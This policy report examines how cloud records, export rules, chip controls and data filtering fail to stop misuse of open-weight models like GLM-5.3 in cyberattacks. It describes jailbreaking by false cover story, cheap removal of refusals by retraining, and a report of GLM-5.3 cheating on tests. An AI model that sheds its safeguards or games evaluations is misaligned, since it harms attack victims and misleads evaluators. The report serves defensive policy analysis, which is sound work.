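Someone who wants to ransom a hospital could rent a server with eight high-end chips, about what Saxe expected attackers to need for GLM-5.2, and run a copy of the model with its refusals removed. To the cloud operator, this customer would look much like a startup testing a chatbot.

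### What the records show

Cloud operators keep detailed records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists records of chip type, hours of use, connections between chips, power draw and network capacity used. The operator also has the customer's account and payment details.

| Question | What ordinary records show | What would settle it |
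|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | A name, a payment method, login addresses | Proof of identity and ownership |
| How much computing power do they use? | Number of chips, hours, power | A measurement of how busy the chips are |
| Is it AI work? | Hints from power and network use | A program that classifies workloads, if it is accurate enough |
| Which model is running? | Perhaps a very large download | Access to the files or memory, or proof from the hardware |
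| What is the model doing? | Almost nothing | The prompts and answers |

An operator can sometimes guess which model a customer runs. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a download of that size from Hugging Face can show up in network records even though encryption hides the contents. If the customer hasn't encrypted the disk, the operator could also compute a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with those of published models. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a privately retrained copy wouldn't match.

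Even if a cloud operator knew which model a customer was running, it could infer little about whether the customer was misusing it. For example, Hugging Face investigated a break-in with GLM-5.2, which an attacker could also use to carry out a break-in.

Operators are better at catching misuse that produces suspicious traffic. A machine that probes thousands of strangers' computers is conspicuous, and if a victim reports its network address, the operator can identify the account that rented it. A ransomware writer can avoid this by generating the program on the rented server and launching the attack from somewhere else.

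### How Microsoft cut off a customer without reading its data

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

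Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft's investigators had reviewed the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

Such records could show where the ministry kept its data and which services it paid for, but not that the files were phone calls, since the same storage could have held satellite images. The journalists learned that from leaked documents and interviews. In May, Microsoft had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company learned what to look for from the Guardian's report in August.

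The ministry was also far easier to investigate than most customers because it had a large contract and had dealt with many Microsoft employees, so there was correspondence to search. Someone who rents one server with a credit card leaves only a few billing records.

The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. Microsoft could stop the unit from using its services, but by then the unit had probably taken the recordings elsewhere. A customer with a copy of an open-weight model can leave even more easily, because the file is much smaller than the recordings and anyone can download it again.

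### Checking who the customer is

Cloud operators could learn more about their customers before renting machines to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a thorough know-your-customer check for companies that sell chips abroad, and a cloud operator could follow much the same steps. The seller collects the buyer's legal name, registration number, owners, executives and intended use. It then compares the names with government lists of restricted parties, preferably with software that searches company filings for hidden links. Finally, it certifies that it found no warning signs or explains how it resolved them.

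The seller can also compare the declared use with the buyer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology lab using an unusually large amount of computing power, which might justify a closer look.

They rate the identity checks as moderately effective and the line-of-business comparison as weak. They base these ratings on judgement rather than tests, but their reasons are convincing. The screening software can only find links that are in its data, and a determined buyer can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order. An identity check before a sale also cannot detect what the buyer does afterwards.

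Checks of this kind suit large customers. A company that wants thousands of chips has owners, premises and accounts to examine, and the sale brings in enough to cover the cost of the work. Renting eight chips for a day costs a few hundred dollars, which is too little to fund the same checks. An operator could still ask small customers for an identity document, which would deter some criminals and give the police a name to investigate, though other criminals would use stolen documents.

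A customer who fails one operator's check can try another, or split the work among several so that none of them notices its size. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as American banks do when they suspect fraud. But sharing warnings would also spread one operator's mistakes, so it runs into the problem that Belo's ban raised.

The Biden administration's order of October 2023 called for American cloud operators to verify foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that critics consider such checks incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs a large cloud business.

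The US government has since revived the idea in its chip export controls. A rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) makes it a condition of exporting certain advanced chips to China that the recipient uses rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In effect, the US government relies on data centres in China to screen their own customers.

### Counting operations

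An operator that can't see what a customer computes can still estimate how much. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits based on a simple formula, which Heim and colleagues also used:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. If the operator can't measure utilisation, it can assume a typical value or infer one from the chips' power draw. The operator adds up the computation used by all of a customer's jobs, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports large users to the government twice a year.

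Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives these totals:

| Use | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 H100s for one day | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |

The larger job uses 3,750 times as much computation if both run at the same utilisation, but it reaches only about a tenth of the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The single server would take about 100 years to reach that threshold.

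The threshold is meant for training, and running a finished model takes far less computing power. A server that produced only 100 words a second would write more than eight million words in a day, far more than the text of any ransomware program.

A government could lower the threshold until it covered one server used for one day, but it would then receive reports on a huge number of startups and university groups. It would learn how long each had used its chips, but not why. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. They treat checks on use as one layer of enforcement and don't expect them to stop the most determined opponents.

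### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't get advanced American chips at home could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had concluded in 2009 that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

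BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on the chips themselves.

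The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule text quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case.

A volume is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. The unit comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the chip rule of October 2023. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by the bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and its score is the same either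 way:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An earlier American quota supports this figure. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is also 15,800 TPP per chip. About 330 of Nvidia's newer, faster B200 chips would reach the threshold.

TPP measures a customer's capacity at one moment, not the work it does over time. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation could perform 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU's threshold, without exceeding the limit in the November rule. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together only if they share resources and work as a unified whole. A company might therefore stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected centres, though this would be less convenient.

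An operator can mostly apply this test without reading anyone's data. It needs to know who owns the customer and how many chips the customer can use. The rule requires robust checks on direct and indirect ownership, and under BIS's existing guidance, exporters can't protect themselves by avoiding awkward information. Hidden ownership will still be a problem, as it is for Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies.

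The licence requirement has one exception that depends on use. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. A Chinese company could claim to run one and use the chips for something else. To check the claim, the operator would need to know what the software was doing, and its records don't show that.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

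None of this would affect someone who rents one server. The threshold equals 95 servers with eight H100s each, and the rule applies to companies from particular countries, regardless of what they compute. BIS mentions cyber-espionage, and running models as well as training them, but it is worried about what states and large firms can do. The rule also removes the Biden administration's export category for model weights.

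### Inferring the work from the load

Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy for weeks and moves a great deal of data between them, whereas a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using only measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity.

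Those results come from customers who weren't trying to hide anything. Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when they spread it across several operators. A customer could, for example, vary the load artificially, which would waste some chip time. No published study gives the false alarm rate for power measurements alone.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would reveal almost nothing about the meaning of the text a model writes, which is what matters in the hospital case. The load can suggest that a customer is running a language model, but a given model does nearly the same arithmetic for each word, whether the word belongs to a ransomware program or a school play.

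Goemans and colleagues see one possible exception. Some harmful tasks, such as having a model search a large body of code for security flaws, benefit from very large amounts of computing power. An operator might notice a sudden jump in use by a customer with no known reason for it. But honest security companies do the same work, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that such heavy use will stay unusual enough to stand out. It will probably become common as more businesses leave AI agents running all day.

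### Reading the customer's data

An operator has to read a model's text to know what it is writing. On a managed model service, an automated filter can check the traffic and save a log for inspection only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Goemans and colleagues suggest this design because it leaves most customers' text uninspected.

Rented machines have no such point of inspection, so the operator would have to install a monitoring program inside the customer's system or read the machine's memory from outside. It can sometimes read the memory through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, but it would then have to find the text among huge amounts of other data. A customer who rents a whole physical machine may not use the operator's hypervisor.

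Contracts and laws are also obstacles to monitoring. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except in limited circumstances. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store. Under EU data-protection law, a cloud company that processes personal data for a customer generally has to follow that customer's instructions. An operator could write monitoring into its contracts, but a hospital or bank would then have to explain to its regulator why a supplier was reading patients' or clients' records.

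Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising in combination. An operator might inspect a few logs only if a filter had flagged dangerous content, computing use had jumped, and neither fit the customer's verified business. This is a sensible way to limit intrusion, but it works best where the operator already runs the filter. On rented machines the operator lacks the filter's warnings, and the other two signals would mostly pick out fast-growing customers.

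They also question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Customers who dislike being monitored can move to a competitor, and those with something to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

### When the operator can't look

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or moving across a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. While the data is decrypted, an operator who controls the machine could in principle read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

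Confidential computing moves trust from the operator to the hardware. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its basic software is genuine and uses the key to sign a report on what is running, a step known as attestation. The customer checks this report remotely and only then sends the decryption key for the weights and data. The hardware then prevents the operator's software from reading them.

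Nvidia offers confidential computing across several chips and, in January 2026, announced a system that extends it to a rack of 72. Ansari describes confidential computing on the H100 as limited to work that fits on a single chip, which would exclude the largest models, but that limit is out of date. Someone who wants to run a large open-weight model without the operator seeing it can therefore do so on hardware that Nvidia promotes for privacy.

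The protection isn't perfect. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier systems of this type, for instance by measuring tiny differences in timing or power use. But a cloud company that attacked its customers' machines this way would break the promise of protection it sold them, so these weaknesses are unlikely to become a routine method of enforcement.

Under confidential computing, the operator still has billing and usage records and can still close an account that police connect with an attack, but it can no longer check for itself whether the police are right.

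The same hardware could also help enforcement. An operator might rent machines only to customers who run an approved program that filters dangerous requests. The hardware would prove that the filter was present without revealing the prompts to the operator. Ansari considers this sort of proof plausible but says it needs more research before regulators could depend on it. This approach would also need a filter that works well without human review, and every other operator would have to require the filter too, or the customers it was meant to stop would rent elsewhere.

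### A condition in GLM-5.3's licence

Z.ai tried to influence hosts through its licence, without controlling any machines. The GLM-5.3 licence is otherwise permissive, but it requires a security review of large companies that host the model. This could have some effect, because a large hosting company is easy to identify, has a legal department and has something to lose in a lawsuit.

The licence clause does much less about rented machines, where the cloud operator may not count as a host. The model file also runs without checking whether anyone has complied. To enforce the clause, Z.ai would have to discover the breach and sue the company, possibly in a foreign court, while the model kept working. A criminal who plans to blackmail a hospital using a private copy is unlikely to be deterred by a licence.

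### Putting the rules into the chips

Since operators see so little, and people who own their machines have no operator, some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce rules. Some of these proposals are much closer to working than others.

| Proposal | What the chip would do | What existed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Prove roughly where it is | A basic prototype on the H100; Nvidia was developing its own version |
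| Operation counter | Record how much work it has done | Counters for engineers, which aren't secure against tampering |
| Expiring licence | Slow down or stop without regular approval | Detailed designs, but no AI chip that works this way |
| Approved models only | Refuse to run any other model | A proposal |

The location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes two thousandths or less, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther off, but has few ways to make it seem closer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the checks would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and at most $12.5 million a year for the servers. A bill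 that would require such checks on exported chips passed a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026. The checks would help catch smugglers, but they wouldn't show what model a chip is running.

With an expiring licence, someone outside the data centre could disable or slow a chip by withholding renewal. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control a part the chip can't work without, and would shut that part down if a new digital licence didn't arrive in time. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In a milder version, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed.

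Limiting chips to approved models would do the most about misuse, but it is the least developed proposal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists "Restricting chips to only run approved models" among ways to police a possible international halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. Even in this paper, the idea ranks last among five ways to check the use of chips that their owners have declared.

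Games consoles run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. An AI chip could likewise check a signature on the weights before loading them. If someone retrained the model to remove its refusals, the signature would no longer match and the chip would reject the file. This would restore some of the control a developer loses when it publishes the weights, because users could run the model but not retrain it to remove its refusals, though they could still try to jailbreak it.

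The H100 already checks that its own basic software carries a valid signature, but extending this check to models is much harder, because a chip cannot distinguish the numbers in a language model from those in a weather forecast. To stop people from disguising one as the other, the chip would have to reject every unapproved program. Scientists, game developers and anyone else who writes their own software for these chips would then need permission for ordinary work.

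The approved list would also strengthen every objection to gatekeepers. Ng's team couldn't have turned to an open-weight model after a refusal unless the same authority had approved it. Researchers who retrain models to make them safer, or to teach them a neglected language, would need a signature for each version. A customer can get around a hosting company's mistaken ban by switching hosts, but switching wouldn't help if the chip mistakenly rejected the model.

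Whoever issues the permits could disable another country's data centres, and Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could switch off a chip. That might reassure the governments with a vote, but the others would have good reason to buy chips from a country that didn't build in the switch.

Small groups of chips would be the hardest to bring under any such system. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of fewer than eight H100s. Chips that enforced their own rules wouldn't need to be found, but they would help only if people stopped using the chips already sold. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure controls of this kind, and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, enough chips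 would have reached users between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

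## What open-weight models offer on private hardware

Chips that can enforce rules on their use are years away, so for now nobody can stop people from running a downloaded model on machines they own. How much this helps a criminal depends first on how good the model is.

### Measuring the lag

In July 2026 AISI compared the hacking abilities of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models to measure the capability lag. This is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

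The first test had 70 short tasks, each on a narrow skill such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of them suited a technical person who knew little about security. Another 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

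GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although the top level had only eight tasks, which is very few to judge by. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking at release. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

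AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. Nobody defended them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. When a model got stuck, the testers also couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It didn't claim that the lag would stay short. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and it couldn't tell from the July results whether open-weight models would make similar ones.

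The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, got a similar result for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 for hacking, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 across all subjects, a lag of six months. These lags don't measure the gap in ability between the models, which varied a lot between subjects.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
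|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| CTF Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

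The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, but the gaps are much wider on long programming and hacking tasks. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is a good reason to discount developers' own scores.

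### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on the simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

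Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. The last stage is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 did reach it. Its weights came out about a month after the date Moonshot had set for Kimi K3's. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks on its own. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of open-source programs in 4% of tasks and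 Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. It scored 61.1% on the ExploitBench test, where the best American model scored 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best American model scored 44.4%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. As Vonk explains, CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts at each task, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, and CAISI used the best American models it had tested by September. Both can be right, because GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, but by then the best models were more capable. For a hospital with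 old software, it matters more that attackers can now download something close to Mythos Preview than that better models exist.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had publicly predicted that such abilities would spread, so it had reasons to rate GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI's less dramatic assessment makes the general finding easier to trust. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, also reported successes in multistage attacks, but it found the model breaking instructions, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Because real targets have no answer key, a model that cheats on tests may be less useful in attacks than its scores suggest.

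Two of Anthropic's trials show how little human work an attack may need. In one, a researcher pointed GLM-5.3 at a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In the other, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. Expert researchers ran both trials in a sandbox, and a novice might not know what to ask for or when the model had gone wrong. In June, a researcher told Axios that attackers wanted to use AI for attacks on a much larger scale but didn't yet have the skill.

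The strongest open-weight model changed again in the autumn. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by 3 December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That ranking doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than GLM-5.3 at hacking.

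### Biology is harder to judge

There is much less evidence on biology, and most of it concerns whether models answer questions at all. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't score whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

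GLM-5.2 scored close to closed models on general science questions, which suggests it knows a lot of biology. But exam questions are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work, so the four-month lag in hacking shouldn't be assumed to apply to biological weapons. OpenAI hopes a host would notice such a long project, but there is no host to notice it when the model runs on a private machine.

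### How easily the refusals come off

Without modification, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI set without saying that anyone meant harm. A user who asked for a program to ransom a hospital would therefore probably be refused, but might well avoid a refusal by not mentioning that purpose.

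Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with three simple techniques. Vonk reports 50 runs of each in a simulated world. Giving the model a false story about why it was attacking worked in 64% of runs. The other two techniques worked in 92% and 100% of runs, but they require control over the software around the model or over the weights themselves.

None of the three methods worked against Claude with its safeguards on. But only the false story is a fair comparison of the two models' safeguards, because Anthropic's customers can't attempt the other two. The comparison shows the advantage of keeping the weights private at least as clearly as it shows that Anthropic trains better refusals.

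Changing the weights was also cheap. According to Vonk, Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours, worth roughly $4,400, to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practiced team would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200, which would take a little over three days on a server with eight chips.

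Most people don't have to pay even the $1,200, because one person can pay it and share the result. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, and anyone can download one for free. The skill of the average criminal therefore matters fairly little at this step, since a developer would have to stop the most skilled person willing to share a copy.

A startup called Abliteration sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without the built-in refusals. It announced the model on 31 August, about three days after Z.ai published the weights, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The company offers it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. The model still won't write sexual content involving children or text about self-harm. Customers don't need their own hardware because the company hosts the model, with looser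 rules. It could in principle ban a customer it caught attacking a hospital, but SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* notes that it hadn't yet put robust identity checks in place.

### What Hugging Face carries and what it removes

Most people looking for an altered model would go to Hugging Face. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer on 11 November. The number is less alarming than it sounds because a tag doesn't show that a model is any good at hacking, and many small models aren't. One altered copy of GLM-5.3 is more useful to a criminal than thousands of weak models.

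Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised its use for offensive hacking. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, under a less provocative name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The creator claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The site also still hosted models that other people advertised for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested whether it could produce working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

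The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. Removing refusals makes a model more useful to criminals, but also to security testers and people tired of pointless refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that this just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research showed that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses, said he felt "a bit torn". Hugging Face seems to have acted on a label, and a creator can avoid that kind of enforcement by choosing a less revealing name.

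A stricter policy would still have some effect. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering models without safeguards to everyone. The files are also huge, so storing them and sending them to thousands of people costs money. If Hugging Face stopped hosting them, people would turn to other sites or share files directly, which would be slower, and riskier because a stranger might have tampered with the copy.

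### The machine it takes

A model's memory needs follow from its size. Each weight takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory for the weights in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a figure of 320 billion weights. The higher figure looks more likely because 700 billion weights at eight bits each would take 700 GB, close to the 756 GB reported for the published files.

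An Nvidia H200, one of the chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 takes up 756 GB, so it needs at least six of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, which have 1,128 GB. That leaves 372 GB for the model's record of the text it has read and written so far. An agent working through a long attack needs a lot of this memory, and so does anyone running several agents at once.

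People can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which usually lowers its quality somewhat, or they can choose a smaller model. One of the altered models Stokel-Walker found has 35 billion weights, a twentieth as many as GLM-5.3.

| Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 billion | 8 | About 700 GB (756 GB reported) | Six 141 GB chips |
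| 700 billion | 4 | About 350 GB | Three 141 GB chips |
| 35 billion | 8 | 35 GB | One workstation card with 48 GB |
| 35 billion | 4 | 17.5 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |

A workstation for the smaller model costs thousands of dollars, and many programmers and gamers already own a similar machine. But the results for GLM-5.3 don't apply to a model a twentieth of its size. AISI and CAISI tested the largest open-weight models because those are the most dangerous. A small model can probably write a convincing phishing email, but there is no comparable evidence that it can build a browser exploit. GLM-5.3-Flash built one, which suggests that the amount of hardware needed for such attacks will keep falling.

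A server for the full model typically sells for several hundred thousand dollars. At full load it draws about ten kilowatts, several times what an ordinary wall socket can supply. Few lone criminals would buy one, but a state or a successful ransomware gang could, and so could a company like Hugging Face that wants to keep its logs private.

Renting is far cheaper. The $4,400 for Anthropic's 2,200 chip-hours implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate:

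| Eight chips for | Cost |
|---|---|
| One hour | $16 |
| One day | $384 |
| One week | $2,688 |
| One year | About $140,000 |

If a server cost $300,000, buying it would become cheaper than renting only after more than two years of round-the-clock use, even without counting electricity. A renter still depends on a cloud operator, but not on the model's developer. A criminal can run GLM-5.2 the way CAISI did when it tested the model, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on rented cloud machines, without using any of Z.ai's services.

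Running a model privately can easily cost several times as much as using the same model through a hosting company. The company spreads a server's cost over many customers, while a private user pays for the whole machine even when it is idle. GLM-5.3-Flash's eight-hour attack on Chrome would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices. Renting an eight-chip server for eight hours costs $128, although a smaller model may not need all eight chips. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That $46 would rent the server for less than three hours, and a single agent working step by step would probably need longer. The extra cost would matter little to a criminal hoping for a large ransom, but it might matter to someone who only wants to send cheap scam messages.

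### Training data with the dangerous parts left out

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, so any protection has to be in place by then. One option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge even after someone removes its refusals.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made. This is a modest gain for safety, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and careful reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the model for everyone else.

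Filtering probably works better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models, with about seven billion weights. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects only against misuse of information that an attacker can't look up.

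Stokel-Walker found that by 11 November, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, someone was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face. Removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, so filtering should last longer than refusals. It is still unknown how much extra training on hacking material would reverse the 9.5-point drop. Such material is easy to find, so the drop may not last long once a capable team wants to reverse it.

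Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. The company presented the model as a defensive tool, and Hugging Face's use of the previous model to investigate a break-in shows that defenders benefit. But one developer's restraint has little effect if criminals can download a competitor's model instead.

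### Refusals built to survive retraining

Developers can also try to train refusals that are hard to remove. Most proposed methods simulate attempts to retrain the model and teach it to resist them. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A defence can look strong because its inventors tested it against the wrong attacks, and nobody can repair it once the weights are public.

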